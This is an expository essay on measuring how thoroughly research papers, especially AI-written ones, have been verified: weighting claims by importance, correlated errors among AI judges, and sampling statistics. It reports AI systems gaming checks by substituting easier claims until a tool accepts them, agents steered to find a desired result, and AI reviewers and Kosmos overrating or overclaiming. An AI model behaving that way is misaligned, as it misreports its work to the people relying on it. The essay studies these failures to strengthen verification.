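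Only one ScientistOne paper failed the comparison of method and code. It described a solver in which a language model guided an evolutionary search, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Neither the tags nor a rerun would have exposed this mismatch.

### Replication, and fields without a quick test

Rerunning the authors' code on their data repeats whatever mistakes they made. A replication starts again with new data, new code or both. In machine learning this may take a day of computing, but in medicine it can take years.

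Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that an agent analysing a biological dataset cannot test its explanations by running them, as it could with a program. A programming agent can discard each version that fails, so repeated attempts narrow down the possibilities. Further analysis of the same dataset mostly produces more explanations that fit, and only experiments, controls and replications can rule them out.

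They demonstrated this with a US health survey from 2017–2018. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no such link. Each agent could decide whom to include and what to adjust for, as long as an epidemiologist could defend its choices. The first reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). The second found no association (p = 0.855). If each agent had written a paper, both papers could have passed every check in the first table except replication.

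The two agents' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis therefore didn't rule out the link, even though it failed to detect one. The demonstration still shows that an agent told what to find can find it without misreporting any numbers.

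The argument applies less to machine learning, where running the experiment again is often practical. Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be temporary in biology, because agents with access to automated laboratories could run the missing experiments. Until then, they want agents to spend as much effort trying to disprove a result as producing it, for example by looking for other explanations and testing them. Those attempts would count as checks if somebody recorded them. But a biology paper could go years with full coverage by every check on its text, files and code, and no coverage by replication. One combined percentage would hide this, so it makes sense to report coverage separately for each type of check.

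### Claim, artefact and verdict

A check can also return a correct result about something other than the paper's claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes between what the author states in the paper (the claim), what somebody runs, such as a script, a simulation or a formal proof (the artefact), and what the tool reports about the artefact (the verdict).

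Suppose the claim is that a new spam filter does better in both English and Spanish. A checker writes a script to test this, but the script loads the English data twice. Both tests show a significant improvement, which is correct for the data the script loaded, but the Spanish half of the claim remains unchecked. Eigner and colleagues give an example from algebra in which a program tests an identity for a = 2 and b = 3, and someone then reports that the identity holds in general. Even a mathematical proof that a computer has accepted may establish a different statement from the one in the paper.

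A reliable tool's verdict on an artefact can be trusted, but it doesn't show that the artefact matches the paper's claim. An AI system usually translates the claim into the artefact. If success means only that the tool accepts the result, the system can keep revising its translation until the tool accepts it, for example by substituting an easier claim.

The remedy that Eigner and colleagues propose is an audit of the translation. Before anyone runs a tool, the auditor freezes the list of claims in the author's own words. Afterwards, the auditor restates each artefact in plain language and compares it with the claim. Each claim then gets one of five labels:

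- faithful, if the audit found no difference between artefact and claim;
- proof changed, if the claim holds but by a different argument from the author's;
- statement changed, if the artefact establishes something else;
- undecided, for example because the claim is ambiguous;
- not proven, if a faithful attempt failed.

If several labels apply, only the worst one counts. "Statement changed" is the worst because readers would take the verdict as an answer to the author's question.

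Some cases need a person to decide. "The largest value is 0.37" may give an exact value or a rounded one, and only the author knows which. In a trial of the method on two claims, one was ambiguous, and the tools proved one reading and refuted the other. The trial was too small to show how often such cases arise.

### The replacement test

Program verification has a stricter definition of coverage that addresses part of this problem. A tool proves that a program meets a written specification, but the specification may leave something out. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, call a part of the program covered if some change to it could make the proof fail.

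One example is a program that searches a sorted list and returns the position of an item, or −1 if the item is missing. A verification tool proves that the program never reads beyond the ends of the list. But the specification doesn't cover the returned value, so the proof doesn't check whether the program finds the item, and it would still succeed if both return statements returned arbitrary numbers.

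The definition also exposes proofs that succeed only because they rely on a contradiction. In another example, a function is specified to return a whole-number position strictly between 0 and 1, which is impossible. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the tool then proves that a list containing only 42 and 43 also contains 45. Similarly, a research script can accidentally discard all the data and then report that it found no errors.

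The software that completes the proof can list the facts it used, so Tomb and Joshi don't need to try every possible replacement. Anything missing from that list is uncovered.

For a research paper, the corresponding question is whether any recorded check would fail if we replaced the claim with a different one. Reversing both conclusions of the 40-claim paper, from "works better" to "works worse", would not make any of its 32 checks fail, because those checks cover only background facts and reported numbers. The same test excludes a reviewer's note that a section "looks fine" if the reviewer would have written it about almost any section.

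An item counts as covered if the check would reject even one replacement for it, which is a low bar. A number that ScientistOne compares with its log is covered because the check would reject 800 in place of 80, even though it would accept 83. The share of replacements that a check lets through is more informative. In *Beyond fabrication*, searching the files let through 88% of the altered numbers, while the strict checker certified only 1.3% of them. Eigner and colleagues include a version of this test in their audit. They change one assumption, constant or data point at a time and rerun the check. If the check still passes when that item ought to matter, it never used the item.

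### AI systems as checkers

Many of these checks rely on an AI model to read code or judge a description, and often an AI system wrote the paper too. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four ways in which an AI reviewer can be independent:

- It hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work.
- It reviews the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds.
- It isn't subordinate to the system that produced the work.
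- It is a different model, usually from another company.

Some research systems meet few of these conditions. As *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, the AI Scientist and its successor use a built-in reviewer to decide which of their own results to keep. The survey also cites audits in which AI reviewers overrated AI-written papers and rewarded overconfident claims.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the improvement from using another company's model as the checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A checking model is likely to mark a mistake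 as correct if it would have made the same mistake itself.

A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. Ten judges therefore count as ten when r is 0 and as one when r is 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their r was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

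Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Stronger models' errors were more correlated. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The problem may extend beyond language models, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors with decision models, another kind of AI judge.

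Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, but 29 of those verdicts were counted as wrong because they differed from the answer most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Some of the 29 may be defensible, since people often disagree about such sentences. None of these experiments tested claims in research papers, so the exact correlations may not hold for such claims.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. Criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers, so a panel of AI reviewers raises fewer distinct criticisms than its size suggests. But no human had raised 26% of the issues that the AI reviewers raised, so adding an AI reviewer to a human panel brings in new issues.

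Combining AI reviewers can also find more errors. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the planted errors, and replacing the second with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from the difference between the models.

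These findings are compatible. Models whose errors only partly overlap will find more mistakes together than separately, so a second AI reviewer is worth having. But their agreement that a claim is sound is weaker evidence than the number of reviewers suggests. As Eigner and colleagues point out, it is no evidence that the reviewers checked the right claim, because two systems that misread a sentence in the same way will agree about it.

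Suppose two AI checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses were independent, 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) would get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for the errors of the three leading models, about 21% get past both (0.09 + 0.56 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second checker then finds about 31% of the errors the first one missed, while an independent checker would find 70%.

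## Weighting claims by importance

Weighted coverage gives each claim a number for its importance, then adds up those numbers instead of counting claims:

weighted coverage = total weight of the checked claims ÷ total weight of all claims

Suppose the weights for the 40-claim paper are 1 for a background fact, 3 for a reported number, 9 for a claim about method and 15 for a conclusion.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Weight of each | Total weight | Checked weight |
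| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background facts | 24 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Reported numbers | 10 | 3 | 30 | 24 |
| Claims about method | 4 | 9 | 36 | 0 |
| Conclusions | 2 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| All claims | 40 | | 120 | 48 |

Weighted coverage is 48 ÷ 120, or 40%, half the unweighted coverage of 80% for the same checks. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so doubling all four weights would still give 40%.

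The weights also affect which claim to check next. In plain coverage, each claim checked adds 2.5 percentage points. With these weights, a reported number still adds 2.5 points, but a claim about method adds 7.5 and a conclusion adds 12.5. Checkers with little time might still start with the numbers, because tracing a number may take minutes while checking a method can take days.

Researchers already use similar ratios to score the accuracy of AI-written answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures how many of the relevant facts an answer includes, and gives core biographical details more weight than peripheral ones. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that scores that treat all claims alike are insensitive to errors in an answer's key information. Metrics that focus on the key information did moderately better, and metrics that judge the whole response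 captured these errors best.

### Three meanings of importance

A claim can be important because the conclusion would change if it were false, because many other claims depend on it, or because acting on it would have serious consequences if it were wrong. Suppose the spam filter paper's main conclusion is that the new filter catches more spam than the old one, with a lead of several percentage points. Suppose also that only one in a thousand spam messages was a duplicate to begin with. Here are three of the paper's other claims.

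| Claim | Effect on the main conclusion if false | Reported numbers that rest on it | Cost of acting on an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The authors removed duplicate messages before testing | None, because each score would move by about 0.1 points at most | 10 | Negligible |
| The old filter ran with its recommended settings | Could reverse it | 1 | A company buys the worse filter |
| The new filter never blocks messages from hospitals | None | 0 | A patient misses a test result |

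The claim about duplicates is ten times as important as the claim about settings if importance is measured by how many numbers depend on each claim, but the claim about settings is more important if it is measured by effect on the conclusion. The claim about hospitals would do the most harm if it were wrong and someone relied on it, even though it looks unimportant by both of those measures.

How much an error matters also depends on the reader. A hospital choosing a filter has good reason to check the third claim first, but a researcher comparing algorithms can probably ignore it, so no single set of weights based on the consequences of errors will suit both. Celik and Al-Hashimi separate some of these meanings of importance. They suggest tracking the consequence of each unchecked item separately from its "dependency depth", along with the number and age of such items.

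The weights of 1, 3, 9 and 15 depend only on the type of claim, so they don't measure any of the three. A background fact that the whole paper relies on gets the same weight as a date in the introduction.

### Dependency maps

Counting how many claims depend on a given claim requires a map of the argument. *Toward an Engineering of Science* (Ma, May 2026) proposes that authors publish such a map, called a blueprint, alongside each paper. It is a graph whose nodes include claims, evidence and assumptions, with arrows from each node to whatever it supports. Each node also has a status. A claim moves from "draft" to "stated" to "supported", and a piece of evidence moves from "missing" to "cited" to "verified", meaning somebody has checked it independently. Software then looks for faults, such as a claim marked "supported" that has no support, or claims that support each other in a circle.

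The software only issues warnings, and the author decides when a claim is "supported". That label records the author's own opinion, so it shouldn't be enough for a claim to count towards verification coverage. A reviewer who disagrees can attach a "risk" to the claim for the author to answer. Ma has built a prototype but hasn't yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers any time.

Celik and Al-Hashimi's version, which they call a topology, maps a whole research programme. It shows whether a person or an AI system contributed each node, who checked it and when. In their simplest example, a question leads to a researcher's claim, which rests on an AI system's assumption. Somebody has checked both. The AI system then proposes a second claim based on the first, but nobody has tested it, so the team can't adopt the outcome. If the second claim fails its test, or somebody revises the assumption,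 everything that depends on it goes back for review. Without a map, people can easily correct one node but miss others that depend on it, and an error can spread, as one did among OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts.

Some papers already include maps of this kind. The cosmology paper *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026) has a machine-readable registry that lists each scientific claim with its evidence and the claims it depends on. A reader can use it to trace which claims would be affected if a particular result were wrong.

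A small map shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose the spam filter paper reports that the new filter caught 94.2% of the spam and the old one 90.1%, and concludes that the new one is better. Both numbers depend on the claim that the test messages were absent from the training data, and the conclusion depends on both numbers. Three claims therefore depend on the claim about the test messages, because the conclusion counts only once even though it depends on that claim through both numbers. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (Park, 2026) applies the same rule to shared support in proofs.

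One way to set the weights is to give each claim one point, plus one for every claim that depends on it. The claim about training data has a weight of 4, each of the two numbers has 2 and the conclusion has 1, for a total of 9. If an independent replication confirmed only the conclusion, weighted coverage would be 1 ÷ 9, or 11%. With the earlier weights, which were based on claim type, the same replication would give 15 ÷ 30, or 50%.

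The conclusion gets the lowest weight because the map covers only the paper, and most of the claims and decisions that depend on the conclusion are in other people's work. Maps also leave out some of the reasons that support a claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes claim graphs for research into how neural networks work internally, but warns that chains of reasons can go on forever, so no graph should be assumed to be complete. Park adds that such measurements describe one chosen representation of an argument, not a result's intrinsic importance.

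### Adding up weights or requiring every check

If coverage is a sum, checks on minor claims can make up for missing checks on major ones. The 24 background facts in the 40-claim paper have a combined weight of 24, more than either conclusion. A stricter rule counts a conclusion as checked only when somebody has checked every claim it depends on. Nobody has checked the paper's methods, so if both conclusions depend on them, the paper scores 0 out of 2.

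Some systems already work in a similar way. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a paper on AI in teaching and research, has a ledger of its own claims. If a claim fails its check, the software marks every claim that depends on it as blocked, without evaluating them. For example, if the claim that the dataset has 350 entries failed, the software would block a reported effect size that depends on it. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives claims graded scores instead, but a claim's score falls to zero if anything it depends on scores below a threshold.

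Either approach can mislead. Suppose checkers go on to check every claim in the 40-claim paper except one about method. Weighted coverage is then 111 ÷ 120, or 92.5%, but if both conclusions rest on the unchecked claim, the strict rule still gives 0 out of 2. If that claim is that the test messages were absent from the training data, an error could invalidate the results, so 92.5% is much too high. If it only specifies the model of computer that ran the tests, a score of zero wrongly suggests that none of the paper has been checked.

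Celik and Al-Hashimi allow for this by letting a named person accept the remaining debt. A team could use that exception for the model of computer. It would be relying on that person's judgement that the detail didn't matter, but readers would know who had made the decision.

The strict rule must also distinguish claims that a conclusion needs jointly from claims that support it separately. In Park's representation, the premises of one derivation belong together, and a second derivation of the same result is an alternative. Suppose two independent experiments each establish that the new filter is better, and somebody has fully checked only the first. The conclusion then has one complete line of support, but a rule that required checks on everything beneath the conclusion would still count it as unchecked. Authors could then raise their paper's coverage by leaving out the second experiment.

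### Stricter tests for more critical software

Aviation rules require stronger tests for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Developers of aircraft software usually follow a guidance document, DO-178C or its predecessor DO-178B, to get approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration. A safety assessment of the whole system assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, according to what could happen if it failed.

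*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains which kinds of code coverage each level requires. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists how many objectives each level of DO-178C has and how many of them require independent checking.

| Level | Result of a failure | Code coverage required | Objectives | Independently checked |
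| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | Statement | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | None | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | 0 |

Decision coverage is close to the branch coverage described earlier. MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage, and an example shows how it differs from decision coverage. Suppose an alarm should sound if a sensor detects smoke or heat. Decision coverage requires one test in which the alarm sounds and one in which it doesn't, so a test with smoke alone and a test with neither are enough. A program that ignored heat would pass both.

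MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Adding a test with heat alone achieves this and would reveal the fault. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is small for two conditions, but Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of software from five airborne systems in which two expressions had 36 conditions or more. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests a second.

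A research version of these rules could require a different check for each kind of claim. For a background fact, confirming that the cited source supports it might be enough. A reported number would have to come from the right run, and a conclusion would need a replication. Each kind of claim would have its own coverage figure, so checking more background facts could not make up for a missing replication.

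The safety assessment also keeps the choice of level separate from software testing. That separation is harder to copy for research. An aircraft maker knows what each program is for, but nobody knows all the uses of a paper when it comes out.

### Sampling in proportion to money

Financial auditors can't examine every transaction, so they often concentrate on the large ones. In monetary unit sampling, they select individual dollars instead of invoices, then examine the invoice that contains each selected dollar. A $10,000 invoice is therefore 100 times as likely to be selected as a $100 one, unless it is large enough to be certain of selection. The Australian standard *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (AUASB, 2009) notes that 20% of the items in an account may make up 90% of its value.

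The same method works with claims. The 40-claim paper has 120 units of weight. A checker could lay these out in a row, claim by claim, select one of the first ten units at random and every tenth unit after it, then check the claims that the selected units belong to. Each conclusion spans 15 units, so it is certain to be included. A claim about method has a 90% chance, a reported number 30% and a background fact 10%. The checker would examine 11 claims on average. If the checker picked 11 of the 40 claims with equal probability, each conclusion would have only a 27.5% chance of being included.

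Auditors also decide how large an error has to be before it matters to readers of the accounts, a threshold they call materiality. According to the AUASB, they set a limit on tolerable misstatement partly because individually immaterial errors can add up to a material one. Similarly, a research paper might contain a dozen small rounding errors that all favour its new method and together change its conclusion, though none would alone. Weighting claims one at a time would give each of these errors a low priority.

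Selection by value depends on the values in the books, so an item recorded at zero can never be selected. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* says that auditors usually test zero and negative balances separately, because they may point to problems such as omitted transactions. A claim with a weight close to zero is similarly unlikely to be selected, so it seems sensible to check a few of the lightest claims as well. Research checkers also have to assign the weights themselves, whereas invoices already come with dollar amounts.

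### PaperBench's weighted rubrics

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applies importance weights on a large scale in a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Its rubric for each paper is a tree. The top node states that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and each level below divides this into more specific requirements. The lowest levels of the 20 trees contain 8,316 requirements in total, each of which an agent either passes or fails.

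Every node in the rubric has a weight for its importance relative to the others under the same parent, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. Suppose a rubric has two branches, methods with a weight of 3 and results with a weight of 1. An agent that passes every requirement on methods and none on results scores 75%, however many requirements each branch contains.

Without weights, the score would depend heavily on how finely the rubric's writers divided each part. Only 566 of the 8,316 requirements test whether the agent's results match those in the paper. The rest test whether it wrote the right code and whether the code ran, so an unweighted score would mostly measure programming.

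Dividing the weights in this way also partly solves the problem of splitting claims. Suppose a tool splits each of the four method claims in the 40-claim paper into three. If every new claim gets the full weight of 9, the total weight rises from 120 to 192 and weighted coverage drops from 40% to 25%, although the paper and the checks are the same. If the three parts share the original weight, at 3 each, coverage stays at 40%.

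Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions would be "no less valid". They also note that later requirements depend on earlier ones. The rubrics don't show which requirements depend on which, so they suggest adding dependency graphs.

### Who chooses the weights

Weights are partly a matter of opinion, and authors, who know a paper best, have a stake in the score. With no restrictions on the weights, the 40-claim paper could score anywhere from 0%, with all the weight on the conclusions, to 100%, with all of it on background facts. Less extreme weights still give very different scores.

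| Weight of a fact, number, method claim and conclusion | Weighted coverage |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 62.5% |
| 1, 3, 9, 15 | 40% |
| 0, 3, 9, 15 | 25% |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0% |

Showing several weightings like this makes the disagreement visible and sometimes narrows it. People who can't agree on the weights may still agree on their order. If a number matters at least as much as a fact, a method claim at least as much as a number, and a conclusion at least as much as a method claim, then coverage of this paper is at most 80%, whatever the exact weights are.

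A range is less useful for comparing papers. A second paper might have the same 40 claims, with all the numbers, methods and conclusions checked but none of the background facts. Its plain coverage would be 16 ÷ 40, or 40%, and its weighted coverage would be 96 ÷ 120, or 80%. The two papers have exactly opposite scores, so which one scores higher depends on the weights. I expect most readers would prefer the second paper, but that preference is itself a judgement about importance.

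Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Cave*, show how much weights can matter. Their system turns a paper into a graph of claims, evidence and methods, sends AI agents to check each node on the web, and combines the results into one score. It uses both approaches described above. The score is a weighted sum, and weak support for a claim also lowers confidence in whatever depends on it. The researchers scored each graph eight times with different random weights to see how much the score changed.

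Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues also searched for the weights that best separated good papers from bad ones, according to rough labels on a set of 104 papers. They measured separation as the chance that a good paper scores higher than a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A first, broad search reached 0.70, and two rounds of refinement raised this to 0.77 without any new checks. The last round showed signs of overfitting, meaning that the weights had begun to fit the peculiarities of those 104 papers. They don't claim that their weights are uniquely correct.

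Another answer to the objection is to have someone other than the author set the weights. *MAD-Fact* (2025) does this for AI-written answers by giving several reference models the same question and giving more weight to facts that appear in more of their answers. This removes the author's influence, but it would work badly for new research because every answer would include well-known background facts but not a discovery that the paper was the first to report.

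Human experts could do better, though PaperBench suggests that this takes weeks per paper. Outside experts may have competing interests, such as a rival theory. Experts would also have to decide which meaning of importance to use. Aviation authorities chose the severity of a failure and auditors chose money, but no organization has made that choice for research. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* acknowledges that "it is not entirely clear where the weight values come from".

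Authors could instead publish the list of claims, the map and the record of checks, and let readers apply their own weights. A hospital could give the claim about blocked messages as much weight as it liked. But a journal that wanted a minimum score for every submission would still have to pick one set of weights, and authors would have a reason to tailor their checking, or their description of each claim, to those weights.

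## What a partial check says about the whole paper

Suppose a checker picks five claims at random from a 40-claim paper and finds nothing wrong. Coverage is 12.5%, but a reader is more likely to ask whether the other 35 claims are also true. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) address this question in *More Claims, Less Evidence* with what they call the predictive value of a pass, the probability that a whole document has no false or unsupported claims, given that a partial check found none.

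### Missing every error

If two of the 40 claims are false, the check misses both when all five selected claims come from the 38 true ones. The chance of this is the number of ways to choose five true claims, divided by the number of ways to choose any five:

chance of missing every error = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

If a paper makes n claims, f of them false, and a reviewer checks b claims chosen at random, the probability of missing every false claim is C(n − f, b) / C(n, b), where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from n. For a paper with 40 claims, 2 of them false, a check of 5 claims misses both errors with probability C(38, 5) / C(40, 5) = 501,942 / 658,008, or about 76%.

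Calculating from the false claims instead of the checks gives the same answer. The first false claim has a 35/40 chance of being among the 35 unchecked claims. If it is, 34 of the other 39 claims are unchecked, so the second false claim has a 34/39 chance of being unchecked too. The chance that both are unchecked is 35/40 × 34/39, which is again 76%.

### Confidence after a pass

Imagine 1,000 such papers, of which 500 have no false claims and 500 have exactly two. All 500 sound papers pass a check of five claims, and so do about 381 of the others. A paper that passes is therefore sound with probability 500 ÷ 881, or 57%, compared with 50% before the check. This is Bayes' rule, and the general formula is

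predictive value of a pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

where q is the chance of missing every error and p is the prior, the probability that the paper was sound before anyone checked it.

Bańka and Chudziak use a prior of one half in their experiments. This is a convenient assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The same five checks would raise a reader's confidence that the paper is sound from 90% to 92%, or from 10% to 13%. Past audits could supply a better prior. Chen and colleagues found at least one fabrication in 59.3% of the accepted conference papers they examined, so a reader of a similar paper might start at 41%. If a faulty paper again had two false claims, five successful checks would raise this to 47%.

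Whether a predictive value of 57% is enough depends on what the reader could gain or lose. If relying on a sound paper brings a gain V and relying on a faulty one brings a loss L, a paper that passed is worth relying on only when the predictive value is at least L ÷ (V + L). When the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 80%, and five checks on a 40-claim paper fall well short of it.

### Longer papers

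A fixed number of checks becomes less informative as a paper grows. In the table, every faulty paper has two false claims, and the prior probability that a paper is faulty is one half.

| Claims in the paper | Coverage with 5 checks | Faulty papers that pass | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
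| 20 | 25% | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 12.5% | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 6.25% | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

Bańka and Chudziak prove that the predictive value never rises as true claims are added, provided the number of checks and the number of false claims stay the same. Meanwhile, the pass rate for sound and faulty papers together rises from 61% at 10 claims to 94% at 80. If a journal checked five claims in every submission, its pass rate could climb for years simply because papers were getting longer.

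Checkers have to cover half of the paper at every length in the table to keep the predictive value at 0.8. If a paper contains f false claims, the chance of missing them all is roughly (1 − coverage) raised to the power f. With half coverage and two false claims, that chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and a prior of one half then gives a predictive value of 0.8. So coverage has a direct interpretation here, as long as the checks are random and the false claims are few.

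Bańka and Chudziak also give an approximation for large documents, b ≈ (n ÷ f) × ln(1 ÷ q). The number of checks again grows in proportion to length, but the approximation works only when the checks cover a small share of the paper. For 80 claims and a predictive value of 0.8, it gives about 55 checks, although 40 are enough.

They tested the model on claims from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two fact-checking benchmarks whose claims are already labeled. They built sound documents from supported claims only, and faulty ones by mixing in one, two or five claims that were refuted or lacked evidence. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 documents of each type and ran 20 random checks on each. With five checks and two bad claims, the predictive value fell from 0.820 at 10 claims to 0.532 at 80 on FEVEROUS, and from 0.818 to 0.533 on FEVER.

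The close match with the formula is unsurprising, because the labels acted as a perfect checker and the program drew both the claims and the checks at random. The wording of the claims therefore could not affect the outcome. The experiments confirm the arithmetic but give no evidence about how many errors AI-written papers contain or where those errors are.

More checks raise the predictive value, but slowly. For documents of 80 claims with five bad ones, going from 3 checks to 10 raised it from 0.55 to 0.67. Length mattered much less when the number of bad claims grew with the document. With one bad claim in every five, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 at 10 claims to 0.76 at 80. A partial check is less likely to expose a long paper with two or three mistakes than one that is wrong throughout.

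### The rule of three

If errors occur at a steady rate, how much a partial check reveals about a paper depends mainly on the number of claims checked, not on their share of the paper. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains a simple rule from medical statistics, using surgery as the example. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, for n above 30. Likewise, if b claims chosen at random all pass, the share of false claims is below about 3/b with 95% confidence. A hundred successful checks give a limit of 3%, and 300 give 1%.

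The 3 in 3/b comes from ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. If a share e of all claims is false, b random claims all pass with probability (1 − e)^b. Setting this probability to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives b × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05). For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e is about 3/b.

With only five checks, the approximation is poor, because it gives a limit of 60% when the exact solution is 45%. It also assumes that the checks are a small sample from a very large number of claims. In a 40-claim paper, five successful checks can't rule out 17 false claims at the 95% level, because a paper with 17 would pass about 5.1% of the time. When coverage is high, the approximation overstates the limit by a larger factor. For 32 random checks, it gives a limit of 9.4%, or almost four claims in 40. The correct limit is one false claim, because if there were two, 32 random checks would miss both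 only 3.6% of the time.

A paper with a low error rate can still be unsound. If only 1% of its claims are false, the main conclusion could be one of them. The rule means that if the error rate were above 3/b, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. This is different from saying that the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/b.

Assigning probabilities to possible error rates requires a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, compare the rule with Bayesian estimates and find that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results. After five successful checks, for instance, two common priors of this kind, the uniform and the Jeffreys, give average error rates of 14% and 8%. Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious upper limit can distort later calculations. Someone who treated the 45% limit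 as an estimate would expect 18 false claims in a 40-claim paper that had passed five checks out of five. Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever relevant information is available to set the prior.

### Random and selective checks

All of these formulas assume that the checker chose the claims at random. In the 40-claim paper from earlier sections, somebody has checked 32 claims. If they had chosen those claims at random and the paper contained two false claims, the chance of missing both would have been only 3.6% (8/40 × 7/39). With a prior of one half, a pass would have raised confidence that the paper had no false claims, rather than two, to 97%.

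But the 32 claims were not chosen at random. They leave out two reported numbers, all four claims about method and both conclusions. If the two false claims are among those eight, these checks will always miss them, so a pass leaves confidence at the initial 50%.

If false claims are equally likely to be anywhere in the paper, the selective check is no worse than a random one and would also miss two of them 3.6% of the time. With random selection, this figure holds wherever the errors are, but to rely on it for a selective check, the reader needs to know how the errors are distributed.

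### Where the errors are

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful figures on this question in *Kosmos*. Kosmos is an AI research system from the company Edison Scientific that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports on what it found. Every statement in a report cites either code or a publication. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge them without seeing the cited code or papers.

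| Kind of statement | How the scientists judged it | Accurate | Counts that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | Their own analysis of the same data | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | Their own search for support | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | Whether the inference was reasonable, given the findings | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The Kosmos paper gives the percentages and the total of 102. The counts in the last column are inferred from them.

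On these counts, synthesis accounts for 19% of the statements and 38% of the errors. Mitchener and colleagues think synthesis has this high error rate probably because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators noticed that it made excessively strong claims. Data analysis had as many errors as synthesis, eight each, because it had many more statements. A checker who looked only at the synthesis would have missed 13 of the 21 errors.

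The gap in accuracy is large but uncertain. For 11 of 19, the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 77%. The scientists also applied a different test to each kind of statement. For synthesis, they had to assume the underlying findings were correct, and "refuted" meant the inference was unreasonable, not necessarily false. In one example, Kosmos interpreted a small shift in brain fats in cooled mice as an adaptation to cold. The evaluator rejected this because the control group fell between the two treated groups, but added that more data might support part of it.

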